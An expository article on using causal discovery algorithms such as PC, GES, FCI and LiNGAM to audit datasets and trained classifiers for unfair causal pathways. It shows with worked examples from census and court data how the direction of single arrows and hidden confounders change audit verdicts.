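# Causal discovery as a tool for auditing machine-learned models for unfair causal pathways

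## What causal discovery is and what an audit asks of it

Causal discovery is the inference of causes and effects from data, usually data collected without an experiment. A discovery algorithm takes a table of measurements, such as the age, sex, schooling and income of several thousand people, and returns a causal graph. This is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B, that is, not only through other variables in the diagram. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) lists applications in genomics, ecology, epidemiology and neuroscience, where experiments are often too expensive or impossible.

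Auditors of machine-learned models want to know whether a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which decisions should not depend, influences decisions anyway, and through which causal pathways. They can't settle this by experiment because nobody can assign sex or race at random. Researchers have therefore tried causal discovery algorithms on census tables, court records, hospital files and the outputs of trained models.

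### Why the size of a gap is not enough

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted roughly 44 percent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 percent of the women. *A review of causality-based fairness machine learning* (2022) reports that a larger share of the women had applied to the most competitive departments. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) use a version of the data with a gap of 14 percentage points and describe two admissions processes that would each produce it. In one, men are 20 points more likely than women to apply to a science department, applying to one raises the chance of admission by 70 points, and sex plays no part in the decision. This produces the 14-point gap (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). In the other, the choice of department has no effect on admission, and being male directly adds 14 points. Although the gap is the same at both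 universities, a court would want to treat them very differently.

A gap can also arise when the attribute has no influence on the outcome. The 2022 review gives the example of a company that hires religious applicants less often than others. Education makes people less likely to take part in religious activities and more likely to get the job. It is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together although neither affects the other. If an applicant's religion changed but their education did not, their chance of a job offer would not change.

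Anti-discrimination law in the United States makes similar distinctions. Disparate treatment doctrine forbids using the protected attribute in the decision itself. Disparate impact doctrine covers practices that look neutral but fall more heavily on one group, and it allows a defence of business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim connect disparate treatment with the attribute's direct influence on the decision, and disparate impact with influence through other routes. They add that a plaintiff must often show a strong causal connection between the practice and the disparity. Measures such as demographic parity, which only compares the rates at which groups receive favourable decisions, cannot establish that connection, however much data the auditor has. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) state more generally in *Causal Humility* that a fairness assessment often has to explain why outcomes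 differ, as well as establish that they do.

The two imaginary Berkeleys look different once the data include each applicant's department. Men and women who apply to the same department have equal chances of admission if sex plays no part in the decision, but their chances differ by 14 points in every department if sex directly adds 14 points. Discovery algorithms rely on differences of this kind.

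### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A causal graph represents a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation computes the variable's value from its direct causes, called parents, and a noise term that collects everything else. An intervention replaces one equation with a chosen value and leaves the others unchanged, and the causal effect is the resulting change in downstream variables. The strong assumptions lie in the missing arrows because, as Plečko and Bareinboim explain, a missing arrow rules out an influence, while an arrow only allows for one.

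The standard fairness model, a template proposed for audits, sorts the variables into four groups. The first two are the protected attribute X and the outcome Y. X may influence the mediators W, which may in turn influence Y. The confounders Z influence Y and are associated with X, but X does not cause them. In the Berkeley admissions example, department is the only mediator and there are no measured confounders. The template saves work because the auditor doesn't need to work out the causal arrows within W or within Z, but the auditor must still put every variable in the right group and assume that no unmeasured common causes link the groups.

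The model divides a group difference into a direct effect, which runs straight from X to Y, an indirect effect, which passes through mediators, and a spurious effect, which comes from common causes. A small linear example shows the arithmetic. Let sex be 0 for women and 1 for men, let occupation be a score for the grade of a person's job, and let the noise terms be independent of each other and of sex:

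Occupation = 2·Sex + noise

Income = 1·Sex + 3·Occupation + noise

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Income = 7·Sex plus noise. The total effect is therefore 7, the average amount by which income would rise if we intervened to change sex from 0 to 1. Of this, 1 is direct and 6 goes through occupation, because men are two grades higher on average and each grade adds 3 to income. Nothing in the model causes sex, so the spurious effect is zero and the raw gap between men and women equals the total effect.

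Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the same rule to a larger linear model, multiplying the coefficients along each path and then adding the products. In their model, the attribute A affects a decision Y directly and through two mediators, M and L, and M also affects L. If the auditor objects to the direct effect and to everything that passes through M, the objectionable effect is the sum over three paths: A→Y, A→M→Y and A→M→L→Y. The sum excludes A→L→Y because that path does not pass through M.

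The direction of a single arrow in the causal graph can determine whether an audit attributes part of the gap between groups to discrimination or to coincidence. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) compares two graphs with an attribute A, a decision Y and a third variable C that influences Y. If A causes C, then C is a mediator and the total effect of A is the raw difference between the groups. If C causes A, then C is a confounder and the indirect effect is zero by definition. In that case, the auditor must compare the groups within each level of C and average the results.

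### Which paths count as unfair

Even when the auditor has the graph and the coefficients, someone must still decide which paths are objectionable. Binkytė and colleagues treat a direct effect as always unfair and divide mediators into "redlining" variables, which stand in for the attribute, and "explaining" variables, which are acceptable grounds for a decision. The Berkeley case shows that the "explaining" label can be contested. Chiappa and Gillam regard the influence of sex through the choice of department as not unfair, but according to the 2022 review the question is far from resolved, because admissions data cannot reveal why women chose the crowded fields. Zanna and colleagues separate this disagreement about fairness from uncertainty about hidden causes and the direction of arrows. Better data may reduce that uncertainty but will not settle whether department choice is a fair reason.

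The strictest answer is that every path counts. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a prediction Ŷ as counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Here U stands for the background factors that make this person who they are, and A←a′ for an intervention that sets the attribute to a′ and lets everything downstream change with it. The calculation has three steps. Take a woman with an occupation score of 5 in the linear example. Her sex contributes nothing to the score, so her own noise term is 5. Now set sex to 1 and keep the noise: her score becomes 7. A model that predicts income from sex and occupation, with the true coefficients, would change its prediction from 15 to 22, and so fails the test.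 A model that used only the noise term, how far a person stands above or below what their sex would lead one to expect, would pass.

Under this definition, leaving the protected attribute out of a model can make it less fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer sets prices by colour alone, it overcharges that group. If it fits a linear regression on both colour and race, the regression can remove the part of the colour preference that race accounts for, which makes the prices counterfactually fair.

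Path-specific fairness is more permissive than counterfactual fairness. It requires the prediction to stay the same when the attribute changes only along the unfair paths. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes counterfactual fairness as the special case in which all paths count as unfair. In the linear example, an auditor who accepts job grade as a reason for pay would object only to the direct effect of 1 unit, and Chiappa and Gillam would subtract 1 from a man's prediction and leave the rest unchanged.

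Researchers have disagreed about whether causal models are needed at all. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that a counterfactually fair algorithm always satisfies demographic parity, and that an algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to be counterfactually fair. If so, an auditor could compare rates of favourable decisions across groups without using a causal graph. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that for any predictor with equal rates across groups, an adversary can find a causal model that explains the data and under which the predictor is not counterfactually fair. Silva's point seems more important for audits, because the verdict depends on the causal model as well as the predictor, and more than one causal model can fit the data.

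### How the algorithms find a graph

Most work on causal fairness assumes that the causal graph is known. Binkytė and colleagues call the lack of a known graph the main obstacle to using causal methods, and *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (Maasch, Gan and colleagues, 2025) observes that even experts disagree about the graph in complex domains. Learning the graph from data is therefore attractive.

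The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, relies on tests of conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, among cases that are alike in the third, knowing one does not help to predict the other. Glymour and colleagues illustrate the procedure with four variables, where X and Y both cause Z, and Z causes W. PC begins by joining every pair with an undirected line. It then removes the line between any two variables that are independent without conditioning on any other variable, which here removes X–Y. Next it removes the line between any two variables that are independent given one neighbour. This removes X–W and Y–W, because X and Y are each independent of W given Z. PC repeats the test with pairs of neighbours, then larger sets, until there is nothing left to test. In the example, the lines X–Z, Y–Z and Z–W remain.

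PC then adds the arrowheads. X and Y are each connected to Z but not to each other, and they were independent even when Z was not held fixed. If Z were their common cause, or a link in a chain between them, they would have been associated until the analyst held Z fixed. So Z must be a common effect, and PC draws X→Z←Y, which is called a v-structure or collider. The remaining line, Z–W, cannot point towards Z, because that would create another collider and make X and W independent when Z was not held fixed. The tests showed that they were associated. PC therefore draws Z→W, and in this case it recovers the whole graph.

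The search works the same way for any type of data, but the choice of test depends on the type. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, lists partial correlations for Gaussian (bell-curve) data, contingency tables for categorical data and kernel methods for continuous data with non-linear relations. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (2026) warns that a single mistaken test can affect the entire structure. In a finite sample, the order of the columns can also change the result, although modified versions of PC reduce this effect.

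Greedy equivalence search, or GES, uses a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity, rather than a sequence of yes-or-no tests. It starts from an empty graph and adds, one at a time, whichever arrow most improves the score. When no addition helps, it removes arrows by the same criterion. With unlimited data it gives the same result as PC under nearly the same assumptions, but the two may differ on real samples.

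PC and GES both assume that no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones. FCI (fast causal inference) drops that assumption, so its output is less specific. Suppose X causes Y, W causes Z, and a hidden variable U causes both Y and Z. FCI removes lines much as PC does and is left with X–Y–Z–W. The tests show that Y is a collider between X and Z, and that Z is a collider between Y and W, so the line between Y and Z gets an arrowhead at both ends. An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end. Neither Y nor Z causes the other, then, so they must share a hidden cause, which FCI marks with the double-headed arrow Y↔Z. At X it leaves a small circle in place of an arrowhead or a tail, because X might cause Y, share a hidden cause with it, or both. No method that uses only conditional independence can narrow down these possibilities. In favourable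 cases FCI can also rule out a hidden cause, as it would for Z and W in the PC example.

LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, uses information that the other three methods discard. Suppose Y equals bX plus independent noise. If an analyst regresses Y on X, the residual is that noise, which is independent of X. If the analyst regresses X on Y, which is the wrong direction, the residual and Y are both mixtures of X and the noise. Regression makes these mixtures uncorrelated, but by a theorem of Darmois and Skitovich they can be independent only if X and the noise are both Gaussian. If the noise is not Gaussian, some dependence remains and reveals the direction. According to Ni, the method fails when the noise is Gaussian, when it is close to Gaussian and the sample is modest, and when there are hidden common causes or measurement error. The method also requires continuous variables,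 so Binkytė and colleagues could not apply it to their court and census tables, which mix numbers with categories.

### What the algorithms assume

*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists the current assumptions for methods like PC. The causal Markov condition holds that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. Faithfulness is the converse, that every independence in the data reflects a missing causal connection. Causal sufficiency means there are no hidden common causes, a requirement that FCI relaxes. The independence tests must also give correct answers. The standard versions of these methods further assume that the graph has no cycles, which rules out income improving health while health improves income, and that the sample was not selected on the variables under study. A file of current employees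 violates the selection condition if the firm hired women only when they had unusually strong qualifications. Sex and qualifications would then be associated among employees even if they were unrelated among applicants.

Faithfulness is the assumption to doubt most in an audit, because it fails when effects cancel. If the direct coefficient in the linear example changes from 1 to −6, men earn 6 less than women in the same grade, but their higher grades exactly make up for it, so sex and income are independent overall. PC removes the line between them, finds that they are associated within each grade, and draws Sex→Occupation←Income. The graph shows no direct effect of sex on pay, although the true direct effect is larger in size than before. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) describes the classic case, in which birth-control pills raise the risk of thrombosis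 directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, itself a cause of thrombosis. With three variables, the independences don't reveal that a cancellation has occurred. An auditor who knew that occupation comes before income would see that the arrow from income to occupation is wrong, but that knowledge would come from outside the data. Exact cancellation is a coincidence, but near-cancellation is less of one, and Ni points out that guarantees for finite samples often require the relevant associations to stay a certain distance from zero.

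### What the data cannot settle

Even when every assumption holds, several graphs may imply the same conditional independences. Such graphs form a Markov equivalence class and have the same lines and colliders. PC and GES return the whole class, with an undirected line wherever the direction differs between its members.

Sex, occupation and income are enough to show how much can hang on this. Take first a world with no direct effect, in which Income = 3·Occupation + noise. Men and women in the same grade earn the same on average, so PC removes the line between sex and income and keeps Sex–Occupation–Income. Three graphs fit:

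- Sex→Occupation→Income
- Sex←Occupation→Income
- Sex←Occupation←Income

The data rule out only the collider. Ni works through the same three remaining graphs in general form and notes that in two of them the first variable has no effect on the last. A larger sample would make the analyst more certain of the distribution but would not help to choose among the graphs. One piece of background knowledge, a fact from outside the data, identifies the graph here. Occupation does not cause sex, so the arrow between them must run from sex to occupation. The other arrow must then run from occupation to income, because the reverse would make a collider. The effect of sex on income is 6, all of it through occupation.

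Now restore the direct effect of 1. Men and women in the same grade differ in pay, no pair of variables is independent given anything, and PC removes no lines. It finds no colliders either, and returns a triangle without a single arrowhead. Any of the six possible orderings of three variables yields a graph that fits. Knowing that sex comes first eliminates four of them. The two survivors disagree about whether occupation causes income or income causes occupation, and the disagreement is expensive. If the noise terms in the original equations are Gaussian with variance 1, the following equations produce exactly the same distribution of sex, occupation and income:

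Income = 7·Sex + noise (variance 10)

Occupation = −0.1·Sex + 0.3·Income + noise (variance 0.1)

Here the whole effect of 7 is direct. With the same data, an auditor who accepts job grade as a reason for pay would report an unfair effect of 1 using one pair of equations and 7 using the other. The auditor can choose between them only by knowing, from outside the data, that people hold a job before it pays them. The order is less clear for other pairs of variables, since a good income can also pay for the training that leads to a better job.

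Binkytė and colleagues observed the same limits in a simulation where they knew the true graph. They generated 100,000 cases from six variables joined by seven arrows, with Gaussian noise. PC, FCI and GES each oriented four arrows correctly and left three lines undirected. More data would not have helped, because reversing some of those three arrows and adjusting the weights gives the same distribution. LiNGAM oriented every line but produced the wrong graph. With uniform noise, it recovered the full graph, though changing its significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.03 added a false arrow. They note that knowing only that one variable precedes another would have oriented two of the three undirected lines for the other algorithms.

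Applied work usually encodes such facts as tiers. The auditor puts sex and age in the earliest tier, schooling in a later one and income in the last, and forbids arrows from a later tier to an earlier one. The tiers don't determine the direction of arrows within a tier, and even with tiers, different algorithms have produced different pathways from sex to income on real census data.

### The process, the model and its representations

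An auditor can point these methods at three different systems, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others.

One is the process that produced the data. The variables are recorded facts about people, and the outcome is something that happened, such as an income or an arrest. A direct arrow from sex to income in a graph learned from a census table is evidence about a labour market, whether or not anyone trains a model on the table. The arrow matters to model builders because a model that reproduces the outcomes may reproduce it too. Kusner and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a loan. Let Y be whether a client defaults and Ŷ whether the bank lends. If prejudiced employers keep members of one group out of work, membership becomes a cause of default, and lending decisions based on a perfectly accurate predictor of default will reflect that prejudice.

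An audit can also examine the output of a trained model, in which case the last variable in the graph is the prediction, Ŷ. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, run FCI on a model's predictions together with features that a person can interpret, such as a radiologist's notes on an X-ray. They rule out in advance any graph in which the prediction causes a feature. A refused loan may lower someone's later income, but it cannot change the income figure that the model has already processed. This constraint makes the auditor's task much easier. In the triangle of sex, occupation and income, putting sex first leaves only the direction of the arrow between occupation and income open, and replacing recorded income with predicted income settles it.

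The rule does not settle whether a feature influences the prediction or is only associated with it. A model that takes pixels as input may depend on something nobody annotated, so Sani and colleagues choose FCI over PC. In their graphs, a plain arrow from a feature to Ŷ marks a cause of the prediction, a double-headed arrow marks a hidden common cause, and an arrow with a circle at its tail leaves both possibilities open. They also require that no feature determine the value of another, as a person's highest degree might determine their years of schooling. Arrows among the features are no easier to orient, and the indirect effect of a protected attribute on the prediction depends on those arrows.

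The last possible object of an audit is the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each input and uses to make its prediction. An auditor may ask how the network's encoding of one attribute relates to its encoding of another. Some research on face images examines whether these encodings keep the causal order of the labels. The numbers don't come with names, so the auditor has to construct variables from them before testing anything. Time order is also little help in determining causal direction, because a network may compute sex and occupation from a photograph in the same step, even though sex comes before occupation in a person's life.

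## Census income data: different algorithms, different pathways

The Adult dataset is a standard test dataset in fairness research. It contains 48,842 census records with 14 attributes each, including age, sex, race, education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. Researchers use it to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The share of men who earn more than this is about 20 percentage points higher than the share of women. Because the incomes are recorded and not predicted by a model, a causal graph of the data describes a labour market rather than a model's behaviour.

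The table omits much of that labour market. Zanna and colleagues list several missing factors: discrimination itself, inherited wealth, exclusion by institutions, the division of the labour market into separate segments, and unequal access to schooling and occupations. The file records a person's years of education but not whether they could afford to continue, and weekly hours but not career breaks. These gaps affect how an auditor should read an arrow, because a direct effect is only one that does not pass through another column. Suppose employers pay less to people who have taken time off to raise children, and more women than men have done so. A correct graph of the Adult variables would then contain a direct arrow from sex to income, just as it would if employers simply paid women less.

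### Four algorithms and seven variables

Binkytė and colleagues ran PC, FCI and GES on a version of the file with 32,561 records, along with a method designed for fairness work that builds a Suppes-Bayes causal network (SBCN). The network's variables are yes-or-no events such as "female" or "low income". An arrow from one event to another requires that the first comes earlier and makes the second more probable, and the arrow's weight is the increase in probability. The method then uses a score to remove arrows that add little to the fit. This is a looser idea of causation than the one based on interventions. For example, a falling barometer meets the first two conditions because it comes before a storm and makes one more probable, but it doesn't cause the storm.

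They used seven variables: age, sex, education, marital status, type of employer, weekly hours and income. The only background knowledge was a three-tier order, with age and sex first, education and marital status second, and the rest last. Where an algorithm left an edge undirected, they tried each direction that did not create a new collider, calculated the effects for every resulting graph and reported the range. The effects are differences in the probability of earning more than $50,000, and a positive number means women are worse off.

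The algorithms disagreed about the most serious possible finding, a direct effect of sex on income. Only the SBCN contained an arrow from sex to income, so an auditor who used PC, FCI or GES would have reported a direct effect of exactly zero.

The indirect effects varied more. Binkytė and colleagues treated education as an explaining variable, and age and marital status as redlining variables, so that influence through those two counts as discrimination. They counted any path through education as explained, even if it also passed through marital status. PC and FCI produced the same graph, in which the discriminatory part of the indirect effect ranged from −0.003 to 0.184, or from almost nothing to nearly the whole gap between men and women. In the GES graph it was never below 0.119. The explained part reached 0.132 with PC and FCI, but with GES it was either zero or −0.027, a slight advantage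 for women.

The range from −0.003 to 0.184 comes from a single undirected edge, the one between sex and age. The PC and FCI graphs also left the edge between education and marital status undirected, but it could take only one direction without creating a collider. The estimate was −0.003 with an arrow from age to sex and 0.184 with the arrow reversed.

### Reversing one arrow

For example, suppose that in a hypothetical dataset, 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women are older workers. Among older workers, 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women have high incomes. Among younger workers, the figures are 20 and 10 percent. Overall, 32 percent of men and 18 percent of women then have high incomes, a gap of 14 points, although the gap within each age group is only 10.

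The remaining 4 points arise because the men are older. If the graph has an arrow from sex to age, then age is a mediator, and giving women the age distribution of men would raise their rate from 18 to 22 percent. The 4 points are then an indirect effect of sex, and an auditor who regards age as a redlining variable would call them discrimination. If the arrow runs from age to sex, every number in the table stays the same, but age is a confounder. The 4 points are then spurious, the indirect effect is zero, and the total effect of sex is 10 points.

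The total effect estimated from the GES graph of the Adult data also depends on the direction of one arrow. Binkytė and colleagues obtained 0.196 with the arrow from sex to age, and 0.157 with the arrow from age to sex. The arrow's direction therefore determines whether about a fifth of the gap counts as an effect of sex.

Neither age nor sex causes the other, so any association between them in a census file is probably due to selection, for example because women live longer than men or leave paid work at different ages. The tiers did not prevent the problem because they placed sex and age in the same tier and allowed arrows between them. An auditor who forbade both arrows would probably compare men and women of the same age and arrive at a figure close to 0.157. Part of the instability in these estimates comes from weak background knowledge, which an auditor can easily improve.

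The same kind of arrow caused a larger reversal in the COMPAS data, a set of Florida court records named after a risk-scoring tool. Binkytė and colleagues studied the effect of race on whether 5,915 defendants committed a violent crime within two years. PC and FCI drew a direct arrow from race to reoffending, while GES and the SBCN did not. The total effect ranged from 0.050 to 0.125 across the graphs. In the PC graph, reversing the arrow between race and age changed the discriminatory indirect effect from 0.096 against non-white defendants to 0.064 in their favour.

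Total effects were more stable in a Dutch census file of 60,420 people, where the outcome was a person's occupation. The total effect of sex was about 0.3 under every graph, to the disadvantage of women. But PC and FCI allowed 17 causal paths from sex to occupation while GES allowed four, and the estimate of the direct effect varied more than any other. If the assumptions about hidden causes held, an auditor could say with some confidence that women in these data fared worse because of their sex, but not through which paths.

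### The same algorithms with more variables

In 2026, Zanna and colleagues published new graphs for the Adult data. They ran PC, GES and FCI on a table that also included race, occupation and relationship (a person's role in the household). They then traced the directed paths from race, sex, age and marital status to income, which they call salary.

PC produced a graph with a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths through marital status, relationship, type of employer and hours worked. The GES graph was much sparser. It kept the direct arrow from sex to salary but had no directed path from race to salary. In the FCI graph, the only fully directed path from any of the four attributes began at marital status. An auditor using the PC graph could investigate half a dozen possible mechanisms of sex discrimination, while one using the GES graph might conclude that race does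 not affect income in the United States.

These results also conflict with the 2023 results, in which neither PC nor GES found a direct arrow from sex to income. The larger table does not obviously explain the change. PC removes a line as soon as it finds a set of variables that makes the two ends independent, and a larger table offers more such sets, so a direct arrow should be harder to keep. The change may come from the independence tests, the coding of the variables or the use of tiers. These choices may determine whether the audit reports direct discrimination, although analysts often treat them as technical details.

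FCI's results conflict with those of the other two algorithms less than they seem to. Because FCI allows for hidden common causes, it draws a full arrow only where the tests show that one variable causes the other, rather than merely sharing a hidden cause with it. Zanna and colleagues therefore treat its partly directed lines as unresolved and do not infer that race, sex and age are irrelevant to salary. Background knowledge could resolve some of these lines. If FCI leaves a line between sex and salary, for instance, an auditor can rule out an arrow from salary to sex and argue that few hidden variables could influence both. That argument is much weaker for marital status, because ill health, religion or family wealth might affect both it and income.

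Zanna and colleagues distinguish two ways to report the missing path from race in the GES graph. An auditor may write that the analysis identified no path from race under this specification, but the graph does not support the much stronger claim that race does not influence income. The algorithm could use only the columns it received, and because its score penalises complexity, it omits an arrow that would improve the fit too little.

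### Auditing a classifier over many graphs

An auditor can respond to this disagreement by running the audit on many graphs instead of choosing one. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure of this kind for testing whether trained classifiers are counterfactually fair.

They explain the test with an example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused many parents of fraud. A classifier estimates the probability of fraud from a person's income, which lies on a scale from 0 to 1. Nationality is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and the assumed causal model is

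Nationality = U_N

Income = 0.5 + 0.2·Nationality + U_I

where U_N and U_I are the noise terms. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, and the classifier gives him a fraud probability of 0.2. To find out how it would have treated him as an immigrant, the auditor first recovers Bob's own values of these terms: U_N = 1 and U_I = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. (The paper prints U_N = 0 at this point and then sets nationality to 1, but both are slips, since Bob is local.) The auditor next sets nationality to 0 and keeps U_I. Bob's income becomes 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. The classifier is counterfactually fair to Bob if it gives an immigrant with an income of 0.7 a similarly low probability of fraud.

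The answer depends on the arrow pointing from nationality to income. With only two variables, conditional independence tests cannot determine its direction. If the arrow ran the other way, perhaps because the state granted citizenship more readily to people with high incomes, changing Bob's nationality would leave his income at 0.9. A classifier that uses only income would then return 0.2 again and pass the test automatically.

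The procedure deals with such cases in six steps:

1. The auditor states what is known in advance, such as which variables come first and which arrows are impossible. This knowledge may come from common sense, from experts or, in some recent work, from language models.
2. A program draws a bootstrap sample, which consists of rows picked at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original. It runs a discovery algorithm on the sample and repeats the process, typically 100 times. Valério and colleagues use best order score search (BOSS), which tries different orderings of the variables and keeps the one with the best score for fit and simplicity.
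3. BOSS returns a Markov equivalence class for each sample. The program lists every graph in every class and puts them all in one collection.
4. For each arrow, the program finds the fraction p of graphs that contain it and computes the entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It averages this over all arrows that appear in any graph and divides by ln 2. The result is 0 if the graphs are identical and 1 if every arrow appears in exactly half of them.
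5. For each graph, the program fits a set of linear equations and uses them to compute one counterfactual version of each person in the test data. It then gives these counterfactual people to the classifier.
6. For each graph, it calculates two switch rates. The positive switch rate is the share of negative predictions that become positive, and the negative switch rate is the share of positive predictions that become negative. The report gives the average of each rate and a 95 percent interval across the graphs.

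In Bob's case, an auditor with no background knowledge would have two graphs, one with an arrow from nationality to income and one with the arrow reversed. Each arrow appears in half of the graphs, so the entropy is 1. Bob's counterfactual income is 0.7 in the first graph and 0.9 in the second. If the auditor forbids the arrow from income to nationality, only the first graph remains, so the entropy falls to 0 and the counterfactual income is 0.7.

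Bootstrapping shows which arrows depend on the particular people in the data, while listing the graphs in each equivalence class covers arrow directions that no amount of similar data could settle. The resulting fractions are not probabilities that an arrow is real, because a bootstrap sample with ten graphs in its equivalence class counts ten times as much as a sample with one, for no apparent reason.

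### What the restrictions did to the results

Valério and colleagues first tried the procedure on 1,000 artificial cases with a binary protected attribute A and two continuous variables, X₁ and X₂. They trained three types of classifier on X₁ and X₂ alone and then changed A from 0 to 1 under five sets of restrictions. For logistic regression, the results were as follows:

| Restriction | Graphs | Entropy | Positive switch rate (95% interval) |
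|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 0.77 | 0.205 (0 to 0.600) |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 109 | 0.37 | 0.579 (0.500 to 0.667) |
| Stricter ordering | 100 | 0.15 | 0.576 (0.500 to 0.626) |
| No ordering, no arrow from A to X₂ | 100 | 0.83 | 0.184 (0 to 0.592) |
| No ordering, no arrow from A to X₁ | 209 | 0.54 | 0.004 (0 to 0.067) |

Without restrictions, the interval runs from no discrimination to a change in 60 percent of the negative predictions. In many of the graphs, A is an effect of the other variables, so changing A changes nothing else. Once the auditor states that A comes first, the evidence of discrimination becomes strong and the interval narrows. The other two classifiers, a random forest and gradient boosting, followed the same pattern.

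In the last row, Valério and colleagues forbade the arrow from A to X₁, which removed the route that apparently carried most of the effect. The estimate of discrimination was then close to zero, with a narrow interval. The interval's width measures how much the estimates differ across the permitted graphs, so an auditor who imposes a false restriction can get a precise but wrong answer.

The COMPAS experiment used real records of Black and white defendants, 4,920 for training and 1,230 for testing. The classifiers predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years from age, sex, juvenile record, previous convictions and the severity of the charge, but not from race. In the main version, race, age and sex came first in the causal order and had no arrows between them. This excluded the arrow between race and age that had caused the reversal in the earlier study. The restrictions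 reduced the number of graphs from 1,061 to 352.

Among white defendants predicted not to reoffend, changing race to Black switched 42.2 percent of the random forest's predictions, 28.8 percent of gradient boosting's and 26.5 percent of logistic regression's. Changing race to white switched between 28.2 and 39.1 percent of the predictions that Black defendants would reoffend. Race could not directly affect the predictions, so these changes came through variables such as previous convictions, which the causal equations adjusted when race changed.

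The random forest's rate of 42.2 percent had an interval from 41.7 to 42.3, and for gradient boosting both ends of the interval were 28.8. These very narrow intervals do not include the ordinary uncertainty from testing a limited number of people. Even if the calculation had used all 1,230 test defendants, the standard error of a rate of 28.8 percent would be about 1.3 percentage points, and it actually used fewer defendants.

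Valério and colleagues trained classifiers on the Adult data without sex as an input, then estimated how the predictions would change if a person's sex changed. With no restrictions on the causal graph, they found no clear discrimination and a great deal of uncertainty. They then placed age, native country, race and sex before all other variables and forbade arrows among those four. With these restrictions, men predicted to have a high income often lost that prediction when their sex was changed to female in the equations, and the uncertainty interval narrowed. They conclude with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women.

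That confidence has less support than the COMPAS result. The researchers drew only 10 bootstrap samples, which yielded 16 graphs under the restrictions, and a 95 percent interval over 16 graphs is close to their full range. The linear equations also had to treat categories as numbers. Each category became a separate indicator, with 0 for no and 1 for yes, but the equations can produce values in between. The counterfactual version of a married man may, for example, have a marriage indicator of 0.6, which is impossible in a census record.

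The Adult experiment also casts doubt on using entropy to judge background knowledge. Valério and colleagues suggest that a fall in entropy would indicate that the data support a restriction, and a rise would indicate that they do not. But when they added the time order to the Adult data, entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67, even though the order was reasonable, since a person's education or job cannot change their age or native country. They explain that the restriction had removed confident but unrealistic arrows. The artificial data show the opposite problem, as forbidding the important arrow from A to X₁ reduced the entropy of the part of the graph downstream of A from 0.61 to 0.26.

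### Why a narrow interval can miss a hidden cause

Every graph in the collection contains only measured variables. BOSS assumes that no hidden variable influences two of them, and resampling the same columns cannot reveal one. The intervals therefore reflect uncertainty about the arrows among measured variables, but not about hidden confounding.

Suppose we change the fraud example so that nationality has no effect on income. Instead, children of wealthy parents find it easier to acquire local nationality, and having wealthy parents adds 0.4 to a person's income. Three quarters of locals have wealthy parents, compared with one quarter of immigrants. The difference in average income between the groups is then 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.2, the same as in the original model. The tax authority has no data on parents.

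If the auditor specifies that nationality comes before income, each large bootstrap sample will produce an arrow from nationality to income with a coefficient close to 0.2. The entropy will be 0, and Bob's counterfactual income will be about 0.7 in every graph. His true counterfactual income is 0.9, because a different nationality would not have changed his parents. More data would narrow the interval but not reduce the error.

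Valério and colleagues state that their method assumes no hidden variables. This assumption might fail in the COMPAS data, where the neighbourhood a defendant grew up in might be associated with race and also affect their number of convictions, and in the Adult data, where family wealth could influence both education and marriage. They contrast their method with work by Kilbertus and colleagues, who keep the graph fixed and vary the strength of hidden confounding. In principle, an auditor could combine the two approaches by repeating the Kilbertus analysis for each graph in the collection and reporting the widest range, though that range might often be too wide to support any verdict.

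### Graphs over groups of variables

Learning a less detailed graph can also reduce disagreement. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) groups related variables into clusters and learns a graph whose nodes are the clusters. An arrow from one cluster to another means that at least one variable in the first causes at least one in the second. This method needs far fewer independence tests than learning a graph of single variables, so there are fewer chances for error.

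Chikahara's method trains a fairer model rather than auditing an existing one. As in auditing, the cluster graph usually doesn't settle which clusters are confounders. The method therefore lists sets of clusters, at least one of which gives the right adjustment for the true graph. During training, it uses each set to estimate how much intervening on the protected attributes would change the predictions, and penalises the largest estimate.

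For the Adult data, Chikahara formed the clusters by hand. One contained marital status and relationship, another contained education and native country, and sex and race together formed the protected attribute. The method requires that there be no cycles between clusters, which grouping education with native country could violate. Sex or race may affect education, which would give an arrow from the protected cluster to this one. If native country also helps determine how a person is classified by race, there is an arrow back, completing a cycle.

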